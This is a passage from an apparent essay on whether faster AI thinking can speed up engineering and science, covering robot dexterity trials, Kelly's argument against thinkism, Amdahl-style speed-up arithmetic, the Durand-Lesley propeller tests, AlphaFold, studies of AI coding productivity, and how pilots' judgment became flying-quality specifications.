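| *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* | Four tasks in unfamiliar conditions | 87.5% |
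| *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* | Unscrewed a cap after a few demonstrations | 4 of 10 tries |

Simple skills now carry over fairly well. The robot hand's success rate fell only 5 percentage points when it switched to new objects, while two older methods trained on the same demonstrations succeeded less than 5 percent of the time even with familiar objects. The Qwen model succeeded 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for π0.5, an earlier general model. But success rates drop when a task needs a firm, continuous twist or the use of a tool. *DexSuite* (2026) likewise concludes that precise tool use and handling several objects in sequence remain difficult. The numbers of trials are small, and four successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from roughly one in eight to three in four.

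Whether a failed attempt does any harm matters a great deal to an engineer. If a job has ten steps and the robot succeeds at each 86 percent of the time, it completes the whole job only 22 percent of the time (0.86^10). If it can notice each failure and try again up to twice, and if the failures are independent, this rises to about 97 percent. Retrying after dropping a scarf only takes time, but a slip with a rivet gun can ruin the panel.

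General language models do much worse when they steer a hand directly. In *HandsOn* (2026), researchers had OpenAI's GPT-6 choose the positions of a simulated hand's palm and fingers from camera images, the robot's measured position and feedback on its earlier moves. The model succeeded in 1.1 to 7.6 percent of trials, depending on the category of task. Simulated time stopped while the model computed its next move, so its slowness, which would be a problem on a real hand, can't explain these results. Of the 660 trials, 260 ended because the model reached its call limit, and some of those might have succeeded with more calls. The researchers also can't tell how many failures were due to the software that connected the model to the hand.

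### Brooks on touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks argues that most companies building humanoid robots are collecting the wrong data. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and has built humanoids. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money.

Brooks observes that machine learning transformed speech recognition, image labeling and language only after engineers had found good ways to record and prepare the signals. People had been transmitting sound and pictures for a long time and had learned which parts of the signal matter, but they have no such tradition for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, with around 1,000 at each fingertip, and a video of someone's hand captures none of what they detect. He thinks the first profitable humanoid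 robots with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

His most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. This shows how much people rely on touch, but she still lit the match. She had also learned the task with touch and then suddenly lost that sense, which is harder than learning without it from the beginning.

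One commenter on the essay mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and holds a job. Another suggested that software could learn the same tasks from other sensors. Brooks replied that Stenger's dexterity is very different from that of a factory worker or nurse, and that somebody without touch can't reach into a bag and pick out the right object without looking. He said he doesn't object to adding other sensors, but he does object to the plan of learning everything from ordinary video.

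Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had taken the opposite view in March 2025. Scientific American quotes him as calling the gap a "few-years-away problem". Nvidia sells chips for robots, so Huang also has a financial interest in the question.

The 2026 trials support a position in between. The *DexLatentWorld* robot located objects with two depth cameras and tracked its hand through its joints, and it still succeeded 86 percent of the time. But Brooks had already accepted that robots could fold towels using vision, because a loose pinch is good enough and a camera can show whether it worked. Pushing a tissue box is a similar task. Unscrewing a cap depends much more on feeling resistance and slip, and the Qwen model failed at it more than half the time. None of these results comes from a paying customer's factory, so they don't settle Brooks's forecast of ten years.

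### Borrowed hands

An AI may not need hands of its own. Companies regularly send drawings to contract manufacturers and get finished parts back, and an AI can send the same drawings. In Project Vend, an Anthropic experiment, Claude ran a small shop in the company's office while people did the physical work.

Hiring people solves the problem of the fast loop. A technician who solders a resistor keeps the iron steady and sees when the solder flows, so the program only has to specify which resistor to fit and then receive a voltage reading. The program's own loop can run over minutes or hours, which suits a system that is slow but has good memory. An agent with a willing technician could have run Oxide's keyboard pin and strap resistor experiments this way. A good manufacturer also contributes somatic tacit knowledge, and its workers notice when a drawing calls for something unwise.

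Having a person carry out a program's instructions helps less when the adjustment depends on what that person feels. A program can't tell a riveter when to release the trigger, and Checkhov's tiny changes to the sapphire suspension would have been hard to direct by message. In such cases, the worker has to understand the goal and decide what to change, which is part of the engineering. The biology trial suggests that untrained workers lack this skill.

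A company also can't hire people for a skill that doesn't exist yet. An aircraft company in 1932 could employ the best riveters in the country and still have no reliable way to make a flush joint. Its workers, toolmakers and engineers had to develop one together. In *What Engineers Know*, an interview in Invention and Technology, Vincenti says that to gain really new knowledge "you simply have to try things", because nobody can foresee the outcome. An AI could help by proposing trials and comparing the results, but only if somebody accurately reported what had happened at the bench.

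Some existing skills are scarce. *Technical knowledge* (2012) describes a repairman named Tim, whose company and its mining customers depend on what is "in Tim’s head and hands". Only a skilled repairer whom Tim has trained could replace him. An AI could pay for Tim's time, as a human manager can, but it couldn't quickly increase the supply.

A definition of autonomous engineering strict enough to exclude an AI that hires people would also exclude most human engineers. Oxide, for example, relied on a factory to assemble its boards. A fairer test is who has to understand the problem. If the AI decides what to build and test, and technicians carry out steps they already know, the AI is doing most of what Oxide's engineers did. It must also catch the technicians' mistakes, such as loading the wrong reel of chips into the placement machine, and wait for the repair. Oxide's team found that mistake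 in about 80 minutes, but reworking the cards took 96 hours.

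## Why tests take time, and how that limits faster thinking

An AI that hires a technician to solder a resistor has to wait a few minutes for the result, but it may have to wait three years for a biologist to find out whether a drug makes mice live longer. Kevin Kelly's case against thinkism is mostly about the longer kind of wait.

### Kelly's argument

In his essay on The Technium, Kelly argues that thinking cannot supply data nobody has collected. He says no intelligence could work out how the human body functions by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it, or achieve working nuclear fusion in a day by thinking over all the fission experiments physicists have done.

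Probability theory shows what is right about this. Suppose that two explanations of aging, A and B, are both compatible with everything biologists have observed. Evidence changes the odds between them as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if A is true ÷ chance of it if B is true)

If A and B make every past observation equally likely, the fraction is always 1, and more thinking won't change the odds. A new experimental result with a 90 percent chance under A and a 10 percent chance under B would multiply the odds in favor of A by nine.

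But this applies only to questions that existing data can't settle. Old data may also contain answers that nobody has found yet, and a better reasoner might find them. Kelly may be right that the literature on aging contains few such answers, but he assumes this without showing it.

He also claims that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Peter Higgs and others predicted a new particle from theory in 1964, and physicists confirmed it with a collider at CERN in 2012. The prediction was very useful because it gave physicists something specific to look for, but for 48 years they did not know whether the particle existed.

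Kelly's second point is that experiments on living things take days, months or years because cells and animals live at their own pace. He says the slow metabolism of a cell "cannot be sped up". An AI could plan the next experiment instantly but would then have to wait as long as anyone else for the results. He expects immortality, if it is possible at all, to need many generations of such experiments.

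A shorter version, The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, says intelligence also lacks imagination, intuition and perseverance, and suggests that people can supply them. This brings Kelly closer to Cantrill. Kelly's argument about time doesn't depend on this point, since a perfectly persistent program would also have to wait for tests.

### The propeller tests

A propeller is much simpler than a cell, and physicists had known the basic equations of airflow since the 19th century. Yet in 1916 nobody could reliably calculate which propeller would suit a given airplane. The work that filled this gap became one of Vincenti's best-known case studies. *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023) describes how William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University tested 125 propellers between 1916 and 1926 in a small wind tunnel they built on campus under a $4,000 government contract.

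They used parameter variation, which means changing the features of a design in a regular pattern and measuring what happens. Durand's *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* describes the first round, in 1917. The most important feature was the pitch, the distance a propeller would advance in one turn if it cut through the air like a screw through wood.

| Feature | Values tested |
|---|---|
| Pitch, as a fraction of the diameter | 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 |
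| Pitch along the blade | Uniform or varying |
| Average blade width, as a fraction of the radius | 0.15 and 0.20 |
| Outline of the blade | Nearly straight sides or a curved taper |
| Face that pushes the air | Flat or curved |

Durand and Lesley tested all 48 combinations of five features, one with three values and four with two. They had each three-foot-wide model shaped by hand from sugar pine, checked against templates and varnished.

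In the tunnel, a balance measured the propeller's thrust. To find the torque, the operator measured how far a spring in the drive shaft had twisted. He did this by moving an electrical contact around a disk until he heard a click in a telephone receiver. Before each test, the motor ran for 15 to 20 minutes with a dummy hub in place of the propeller, to bring the bearings to a steady temperature. The team also recalibrated the instruments every day.

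Small models are useful only if their results carry over to full-sized propellers. Durand compared propellers at equal values of the ratio

forward speed ÷ (turns per second × diameter)

This ratio measures how far the propeller moves forward in each turn, in diameters. In an illustrative case, a nine-foot propeller turns 25 times a second on an airplane flying at 90 miles per hour, or 132 feet per second, so the ratio is 132 ÷ (25 × 9), or about 0.59. A three-foot model in a 40-mile-per-hour wind would have the same ratio at about 33 turns a second. If the two have the same shape, the air should meet their blades at nearly the same angles, so their efficiencies should be close. Efficiency is the useful power, thrust times forward speed, divided by the power the engine puts into the shaft.

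Instead of carving so many models, engineers could try to calculate a propeller's performance. They could treat each slice of a blade as a small wing, look up the lift and drag of a wing with that cross-section, and add up the slices. Durand and Lesley (1925), in *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory*, tried this and compared the results with their measurements. A slice of a spinning blade doesn't meet the air as a wing in a wind tunnel does, so the calculation needed corrections for the angle of the airflow, the proportions of the blade, its speed, and interference. No generally accepted theory was comprehensive enough to determine the size of these corrections. The method also needed measurements of wings, so it would have reduced the testing but not eliminated it.

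The tests gave designers a catalog of propeller data. According to Painter, the data helped them better match a propeller to an engine and an airframe, and aircraft engineers used it for many years. It became even more valuable in the 1930s, when pilots could change a propeller's pitch in flight. The catalog didn't explain why one blade did better than another, but designers could finish an airplane without knowing why.

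*Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight* (Durand and Lesley, 1926) compares model propellers with five full-sized ones flown on a Vought VE-7 airplane. The full-sized propellers' efficiencies were close to those of the models, but their thrust and the power they absorbed were both 6 to 10 percent higher than predicted from the model tests.

The flight work lasted from May 1 to August 24, 1924, but the engine ran for only about 20 hours in those 16 weeks. One of its two magnetos, which supply the sparks, had already failed during calibration. The engine ran roughly once it was in the airplane, so the team traced a small leak in the intake and changed the magnetos. They calibrated the engine again afterwards and found that it had lost about 3.5 percent of its power, which made the earlier readings less certain.

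Kelly's point about the speed of the thing being tested explains little of this delay. A propeller shows its thrust almost at once, and a gliding run took about 40 seconds to record. Most of the time went into preparing the test and finding out whether the instruments and engine were reliable. Engineers can shorten delays like these with spare parts, better instruments and more staff, but these would not shorten the wait in an experiment that depends on mice aging.

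### How much faster thinking speeds up a project

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as the other parts allow. The same arithmetic applies to a project. If thinking takes a fraction p of the time and becomes s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose a project takes 60 weeks of thinking and 40 weeks of testing, one after the other.

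| Change | Thinking | Testing | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 weeks | 40 weeks | 100 weeks | 1 |
| Thinking 10 times faster | 6 | 40 | 46 | 2.17 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 0.6 | 40 | 40.6 | 2.46 |
| Half as much testing | 60 | 20 | 80 | 1.25 |
| Thinking 100 times faster and half as much testing | 0.6 | 20 | 20.6 | 4.85 |
| Thinking 100 times faster and a tenth of the testing | 0.6 | 4 | 4.6 | 21.7 |

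Instant thinking would make the project only 2.5 times faster, so speeding up thought from 10 to 100 times gains very little. Beyond that point, further gains depend mainly on whether the thinker can manage with fewer tests. Halving the testing saves 20 weeks at any speed of thought, which is a fifth of the original project but almost half of the accelerated one.

Faster thinking also makes it practical to think more. A program running at 100 times human speed could do the people's thinking in 0.6 weeks, or ten times as much in 6 weeks. The extra 5.4 weeks would shorten the project if they removed more than 13.5 percent of the 40 weeks of testing. At ordinary speed, that much thinking would take 600 weeks and save at most 40, so it could never be worthwhile.

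The value of p varies widely between jobs. When Oxide's drive cards had the wrong chip, the 80 minutes of diagnosis took only 1.4 percent of the total time, and the rest was rework. When the processor would not leave reset, a better first guess could have saved most of the time.

### When more intelligence hits a ceiling

Economists describe limits of this kind with a production function, a formula that gives the output from the inputs. Let I be the amount of intelligence and X the amount of everything else, such as laboratories, machines and test time, with both set to 1 at the start. A standard choice is

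output = (a × I^r + (1 − a) × X^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

The number a is the weight on intelligence. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, the formula becomes

output = 2 ÷ (1/I + 1/X)

As I grows without limit, 1/I approaches zero. If X stays at 1, the output approaches 2, so unlimited intelligence can at most double the output. The table shows the output for other elasticities, again with equal weights and X held at 1.

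| Elasticity σ | 10 times the intelligence | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.3 | No ceiling |

Output has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1. At exactly 1 the formula is undefined, so economists use its limiting form, which here makes output the square root of I. Above 1, intelligence can replace the other input so well that output keeps growing as intelligence increases, even with none of the other input.

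Amdahl's formula is the special case of this one in which σ = 0.5, intelligence has a weight of p, and X is fixed at 1. So anyone who uses Amdahl's formula to show that AI progress must slow down has already assumed a low elasticity. The ceiling also depends on X. If AI helped to build twice as many laboratories, and X therefore doubled, the ceiling would double too.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", much as economists ask what one more worker or acre adds to output. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring pilots. He listed five things that could limit a very intelligent AI: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, problems too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

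Kelly could accept nearly all of that list. But Amodei expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, because he thought intelligence would increasingly find ways around every limit except the laws of physics. In the formula, he expected both σ and X to rise over time. He also argued that a small number of discoveries drive much of the progress in biology, and that a few very capable researchers make a large share of them, which suggests that more talent would bring more discoveries. His company sells AI, so he benefits from the forecast, but he and Kelly do disagree about how far the other inputs can change.

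Economists have studied the pessimistic case as the problem of weak links. In Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a product's quality depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together. If nine tasks each succeed 95 percent of the time and a tenth succeeds half the time, the product works about 32 percent of the time. Perfecting the nine good tasks raises this only to 50 percent.

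In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) trace a line of research from Kremer to recent work on AI by Charles Jones and others. The recent work finds that even fully automating some tasks brings only a finite gain if the remaining tasks complement them. Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu reach a similar conclusion in a 2025 paper on intelligence saturation, which divides the economy into work on information and work on the physical world. If the two complement each other, the returns to adding intelligence shrink towards zero until physical production catches up.

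The ceiling in these results follows from the models' assumptions. Nobody has measured a single elasticity of substitution between intelligence and experiments that holds for all of engineering, and there probably isn't one. The elasticity should be low for a study of aging and higher for propeller design, where calculation has replaced some testing since Durand's day.

### Doing more with less testing

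The table of speed-ups suggests a reply to Kelly, which is that if faster thinking soon stops helping, a capable AI should use its thinking to change how testing is done.

A faster thinker could learn more from each experiment. The 48 propellers cover every combination of features because Durand and Lesley didn't know whether the features affected each other. If each feature had acted independently, seven models would have been enough: one as a baseline, two with the other pitches, and four that each changed one of the remaining features. A good theory might have made 41 of the 48 models unnecessary. But somebody would still have needed to test whether the features were independent, because a wider blade may well help at one pitch and not at another.

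Testing every combination also has an advantage over testing only seven models. The 48 models include 24 pairs that differ only in blade width, so every run helps to show what width does, and random errors in single runs partly cancel out. Durand and Lesley, in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers, II*, then added 16 models with different forms, sections or pitch ratios. A better reasoner could save the most by using earlier results to choose the next tests.

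When a test has only two possible results, even the best-chosen test can do no better than halve the number of possible causes, so the most brilliant experimenter still needs about ten tests to find the right one among 1,000 equally likely causes. A measurement with more possible results, such as the voltage at Oxide's resistor pin, can rule out more causes at once.

Running tests in parallel also saves calendar time. Durand and Lesley had one tunnel. With 48 tunnels, each with its own instruments, they could have finished the first round in the time it took to test one propeller, but the equipment would have cost about 48 times as much. In the example of the 1,000 culprits, testing them all at once on 1,000 copies of the apparatus would take one round instead of ten.

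Running tests in parallel doesn't make any one of them faster. Researchers could use a thousand groups of mice to answer a thousand questions about aging, but they would still wait about three years for the answers. If the next experiments depend on those answers, two rounds take six years. An AI can plan for many possible results in advance and run the experiments for all of them at once, which costs more money but saves time. If each round has ten plausible outcomes, covering a second round in advance takes ten sets of experiments and covering a third takes a hundred more, so the approach becomes expensive after only a few rounds.

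Researchers can sometimes shorten a test by replacing a slow subject with a faster substitute. Those who study aging often use a worm that lives for a few weeks, or measure chemical changes in blood that tend to accompany age. These tests address a slightly different question, so biologists then have to find out whether the results hold for people.

Simulation is the most complete substitute for a real test. Kelly grants that computers will someday simulate cells many times faster than life, but says that testing and proving such models has to take place in calendar time. Durand's propeller tests support this. His wind tunnel was a kind of simulation of flight, with a small propeller in place of a large one, and nobody could have known that it understated thrust by 6 to 10 percent without putting propellers on an airplane.

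But the flight tests covered five propellers, not 125. Once engineers know how far a stand-in is off, they can correct its results for designs they never fly, as long as those designs are similar enough to the ones they tested. They then need to spend the calendar time that Kelly insists on only once for a whole family of designs. If validation takes a year and saves a week on each later design, they recover that year after 52 designs. It is dangerous to trust the model outside the range where engineers have checked it, and an AI looking for a radically new design would have reason to use it there.

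Vincenti did similar work himself. In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, he recalls directing a study of wings at supersonic speeds between 1946 and 1948, in one of the first two American supersonic tunnels large enough for aerodynamic testing. Engineers also needed wind-tunnel tests to find out whether the theory was good enough to design with.

### An AI in charge of experiments

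Automated laboratories combine several of these replies. Robots mix liquids and take measurements, and a program chooses what to try next, so each experiment can start as soon as the previous results arrive.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting the model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to make protein more cheaply. They used cell-free synthesis, which uses the protein-making machinery of cells without keeping any cells alive. The mixture has many ingredients that affect one another. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, the robots made and measured them, and the data went back to the model for the next round. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates and cut the cost of a gram of protein by 40 percent from the best earlier result.

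That is about 6,000 mixtures per round, far more than people could pipette by hand. The design suited the problem because each reaction takes hours instead of years and a machine can score the result. Only the six rounds had to run one after another. However, the companies demonstrated the saving on a single protein, people still prepared materials and improved the procedures, and OpenAI was reporting on its own model. The result also does not show how much the model's judgment contributed, because a simpler way of choosing mixtures might have found a good one in 36,000 tries.

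An experiment like this is strong evidence that a program can investigate as well as think, but it does little to weaken Kelly's argument about aging. Robots that work all night can start more mouse studies, but they can't make a three-year study finish sooner.

### What AlphaFold removed

The story Kelly mocked in 2008 begins with an AI that solves protein folding in a few hours. It is an unusually good test of thinkism because a program has since solved a large part of that problem.

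A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. The order of the amino acids is easy to read, but finding the shape used to take months or years per protein. Researchers often did it by growing crystals of the protein and scattering X-rays off them, and for some proteins every attempt failed.

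In 2020 the AI company DeepMind entered its program AlphaFold 2 in a contest to predict protein structures that experimenters had determined but not yet published. Its predictions had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, which made them roughly as accurate as many experiments. By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. For this work, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins.

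AlphaFold therefore removed the need for an experiment millions of times over. Someone who wants the shape of an ordinary protein can often look it up. This should surprise anyone who reads Kelly strictly and thinks that only a new experiment can supply a new fact about a cell.

But the program also depended on the results of earlier experiments. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had determined over half a century and placed in a public database. It also used the sequences of related proteins from many species. When two amino acids that lie far apart in the chain tend to change together over the course of evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. In effect, these sequences record the results of billions of years of evolutionary trial and error. The information was already in the data, though no person could have extracted it by reading.

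The rest of the story, with its nanomachine made from mail-order proteins, has not happened. A predicted shape doesn't show how a protein moves, how well it will do a job, or what else it will stick to in a living body. Protein designers use programs to propose sequences, then have a laboratory make a batch and measure which ones work. The programs have reduced the number of sequences they need to try. A drug designed this way must still be tested in patients for safety and effectiveness, which takes about as long as it did before.

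So the outcome depends on whether past experiments already contain the pattern. They did for protein shapes, because thousands of laboratories had measured the same kind of thing and stored the results in the same format. Biologists have many papers on aging but no dataset as large or uniform, and each new data point about human lifespan takes decades. A fair revision of Kelly's claim would be that thinking can replace further experiments once there are enough of the right kind, and that it's hard to know in advance when there will be enough.

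### Software as a test of the bottleneck

Programmers, including AI researchers, can run a test in seconds instead of waiting for cells, so software should be one of the areas where faster thinking helps most. If bottlenecks appear even there, they need a different explanation from Kelly's.

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, from 2022 to 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised the number of commits (saved bundles of related changes) by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding ones that work alone brought it to 180 percent.

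The gain shrank at each stage between writing code and publishing software. A pull request is a proposal to merge finished changes into a project, and a release is a version packaged for people to use.

| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (1 = before) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
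| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak links. People still have to review the changes and launch the product, and AI had not sped up those steps as much. Their model fits the data with an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means the two are strong complements. That number summarizes the pattern, so it isn't independent proof of the cause.

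Some of the shrinkage may come from the measures themselves. Lines of code are a poor measure of output, since an AI that writes long-winded code will produce more lines for the same work. Releases differ in size, so a team that still publishes every month but now puts twice as many improvements into each release would show no increase in the number of releases.

The researchers also looked at four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. In most of them, more new apps appeared from mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. Either the additional apps are not very good or people haven't found them yet, and the data don't show which. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, where AI may have helped more.

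*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company sells software to other businesses and gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools, so He and colleagues regard the results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

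The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Part of the rise may have had causes other than AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached by April 2026. Output rose about 12 percent when developers started using the tools, and most of the remaining gain came as they kept using them. But developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain effects.

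The increase doesn't seem to have come from splitting the work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in codebases started since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12 percent in older ones. The newer codebases also use more modern technology, so age alone may not explain the difference. Working on older code may well require more knowledge that nobody has written down.

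Reviewing became the bottleneck. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each person had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that AI reviewers covered rose from about 19 to about 84 percent.

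If every change had needed a fixed amount of human review, the company would have hit the ceiling in the production function. It avoided this by requiring less human review and letting AI do part of the job, which amounts to raising the elasticity. Unlike the metabolism of a cell, review rules are set by people, who can change them in an afternoon, although for some products the law or a customer would object.

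It is harder to say whether the company gave up anything important. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and He and colleagues did not detect a rise in follow-up fixes. They conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but note that these measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. Such problems can take years to appear, even when the code was written quickly.

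## Deciding what to build and whether it is good enough

Engineering judgment means deciding well where rules, data and calculation leave more than one defensible answer. Engineers need it to choose what to build and to decide when a design is good enough. For example, no test of newly written code can show whether other people will find it hard to maintain three years later, so somebody has to form an opinion. In some cases, engineers have later turned their judgment into a measurable standard, and airplane handling is one of the best-documented examples.

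### How pilots' opinions became a specification

When Walter Vincenti studied aeronautical engineering in the late 1930s, his professors told him that a properly designed airplane is inherently stable. If a gust disturbs it, it returns to steady flight even if the pilot lets go of the stick. He recalls in Invention & Technology's *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?* that nobody invited the students to ask why. The answer isn't obvious, because a bicycle is unstable and children ride one with ease. A stable vehicle is also harder to turn, because it holds its course firmly.

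Early European designers wanted stability, while the Wright brothers cared more about control. The Europeans had experimented mainly with pilotless models, which must be stable to fly successfully. The Wrights flew an unstable airplane in 1903. In 1911 the British mathematician G. H. Bryan published a rigorous theory of how an airplane responds to a disturbance, and wind-tunnel tests soon showed how stable particular designs were. But designers couldn't determine from the theory or the tests how stable an airplane should be.

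By the end of the First World War, most researchers thought that an airplane should be stable, but not too stable. Meanwhile, pilots were flying unstable airplanes such as the Sopwith Camel and the Curtiss Jenny without much trouble, and thousands of people learned to fly on the Jenny. In 1921, after two years of flight tests, an engineer and a test pilot at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a US government research body, reported that pilots generally couldn't tell a stable airplane from an unstable one. If the forces on the controls were small, pilots were equally satisfied with either.

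By 1935 almost everyone in the field agreed that some stability was essential. Vincenti thinks this was because the pilot's job had changed. Flights had become longer, and constant corrections were tiring. Pilots landed at higher speeds, flew blind on instruments, and took their hands off the controls to work the radio. He concludes that the balance between stability and control "could not have been achieved on purely intellectual grounds".

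Two British researchers reasoned their way to roughly the right answer well before the consensus formed. In the 1910s they argued that aircraft should be stable because nobody would want a machine that needed constant attention, and pilots eventually agreed. But their reasoning did not give designers a number to aim for.

Vincenti devotes a chapter of his 1990 book to how American engineers found such numbers between 1918 and 1943. *Epistemology In Engineering Learning* (2013), a blog post about the book, quotes his list of seven elements in the process. The table lists them alongside the part that pilots played.

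| Element | What pilots did |
|---|---|
| Getting to know the airplane and recognizing the problem | Flew the machines and noticed that some handled better than others |
| Identifying the basic variables and criteria | Little directly, since this was mostly theory |
| Developing instruments and flying techniques for tests | Learned to fly maneuvers that instruments could record |
| Refining opinions about desirable qualities | Formed those opinions over decades, partly without being aware of it |
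| Combining the earlier results into a research plan | Supplied the opinions that the plan had to explain |
| Measuring a range of airplanes | Flew them |
| Arriving at general specifications | Said which of the measured behavior was acceptable |

In the 1930s Edward Warner, a consultant on the DC-4 airliner, wrote the first American set of requirements for flying qualities. A NACA engineer soon tested an airplane against them and found that several requirements needed revising. Robert Gilruth then began a larger program at NACA. His team fitted airplanes with instruments that recorded control positions, control forces and the airplane's motion. An experienced test pilot flew a set list of maneuvers, and the engineers compared the records with the pilot's opinion. W. Hewitt Phillips, who joined the program, writes in *Journey in Aeronautical Research* that this work would be routine today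 but was a notable original contribution at the time.

In *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes*, Gilruth drew on complete tests of 16 airplanes. Some of what theorists had calculated turned out not to matter. One example is the phugoid, a slow, repeated climb and dive that may follow a disturbance. Each cycle lasts about 50 seconds at 200 miles per hour, and its length is roughly proportional to airspeed. In some airplanes the swings grow, but Gilruth found no correlation between this motion and how well pilots could fly the airplane. Pilots corrected it without noticing, so he set no requirement for it. He did require a much faster oscillation, which made rough air feel worse, to disappear within one cycle.

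His best-known numbers concern how hard the pilot must pull to make the airplane turn or climb sharply. Engineers measure such maneuvers in g, where 1 g is the load on the wings in level flight. Pilots called a fighter heavy if each additional g took more than 6 pounds of force, so Gilruth made that the limit. For transports and heavy bombers, which maneuver less, he allowed up to 50 pounds. He also set a lower limit to keep pilots from breaking the airplane by accident. Reaching the highest load that the structure was allowed to carry had to take a steady pull of at least 30 pounds, which means

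minimum force per g = 30 ÷ (highest allowed load in g − 1)

For a fighter allowed 9 g, this is 30 ÷ 8, or 3.75 pounds per g, so the designer had to aim for between about 4 and 6. A transport allowed, say, 3 g could have anything from 15 to 50.

Gilruth had turned a matter of pilots' judgment into these limits, which anyone with a force gauge and an accelerometer can check. A program with his data might have found the same correlations faster, but it would also have needed the pilots, because the specification partly describes them. For instance, the limits on landing forces are 80 percent of what a pilot can apply with one hand.

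He expected to revise the requirements as knowledge grew. Some later fighters are deliberately unstable so they respond faster, and computers move the control surfaces so the airplane still feels stable to the pilot.

### What judgment consists of

Donald Schön, a philosopher who taught at MIT, thought professionals use much of their skill to decide what the problem is. In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), he describes an architecture student who is stuck because the school she has drawn doesn't fit the slope of its site. Her teacher instead imposes a simple geometry on the site, draws what follows from it, and notices effects he hadn't planned, some of which he decides to keep. Schön called this a conversation with the situation, in which the designer tries something, sees the unintended results, and changes both the design and the idea of what it is for.

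Researchers on flying qualities similarly began by asking how to make an airplane stable and ended up asking how hard the pilot should have to pull on the controls. But Schön doesn't say how to tell a good reframing from a bad one. The school design was a classroom exercise, so nobody could find out whether the teacher's version would have worked better.

Eugene Ferguson, an engineer who became a historian, argued in *Engineering and the Mind's Eye* (1992) that engineers think largely in pictures and draw on sensory experience with real materials, and that engineering schools had neglected this in favor of calculation. The collapse of the Hartford Civic Center roof in Connecticut is the sort of failure he worried about. Its designers relied on a computer analysis that treated some of the roof's bars as firmly braced when they were not. During construction the roof sagged about twice as far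 as the analysis predicted, but the engineers accepted the difference. In January 1978 the bars buckled and the roof collapsed under snow, hours after thousands of people had watched a basketball game there.

Somebody with a better feel for structures might have stopped the work, but a more accurate calculation would also have revealed the weakness. The warning the engineers had was a measurement, and a program that compared it with the model would have produced the same warning. The collapse is a reason not to trust a single model of a structure when measurements of the structure contradict it. Practical sense needs checking as well. Pilots knew when a control felt heavy, but most couldn't tell whether their airplane was stable.

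The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building* that a program's builders carry a theory of it in their heads: how it relates to the world, why each part is the way it is, and how it could change. The program's text doesn't contain this theory. Naur described a group that wrote a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, and gave its full documentation to a second group that wanted to extend it. The second group proposed additions that worked around the design, and the first group saw at once how to do the same thing simply within it. Years later, after others had taken over the compiler, patches had made its original structure useless.

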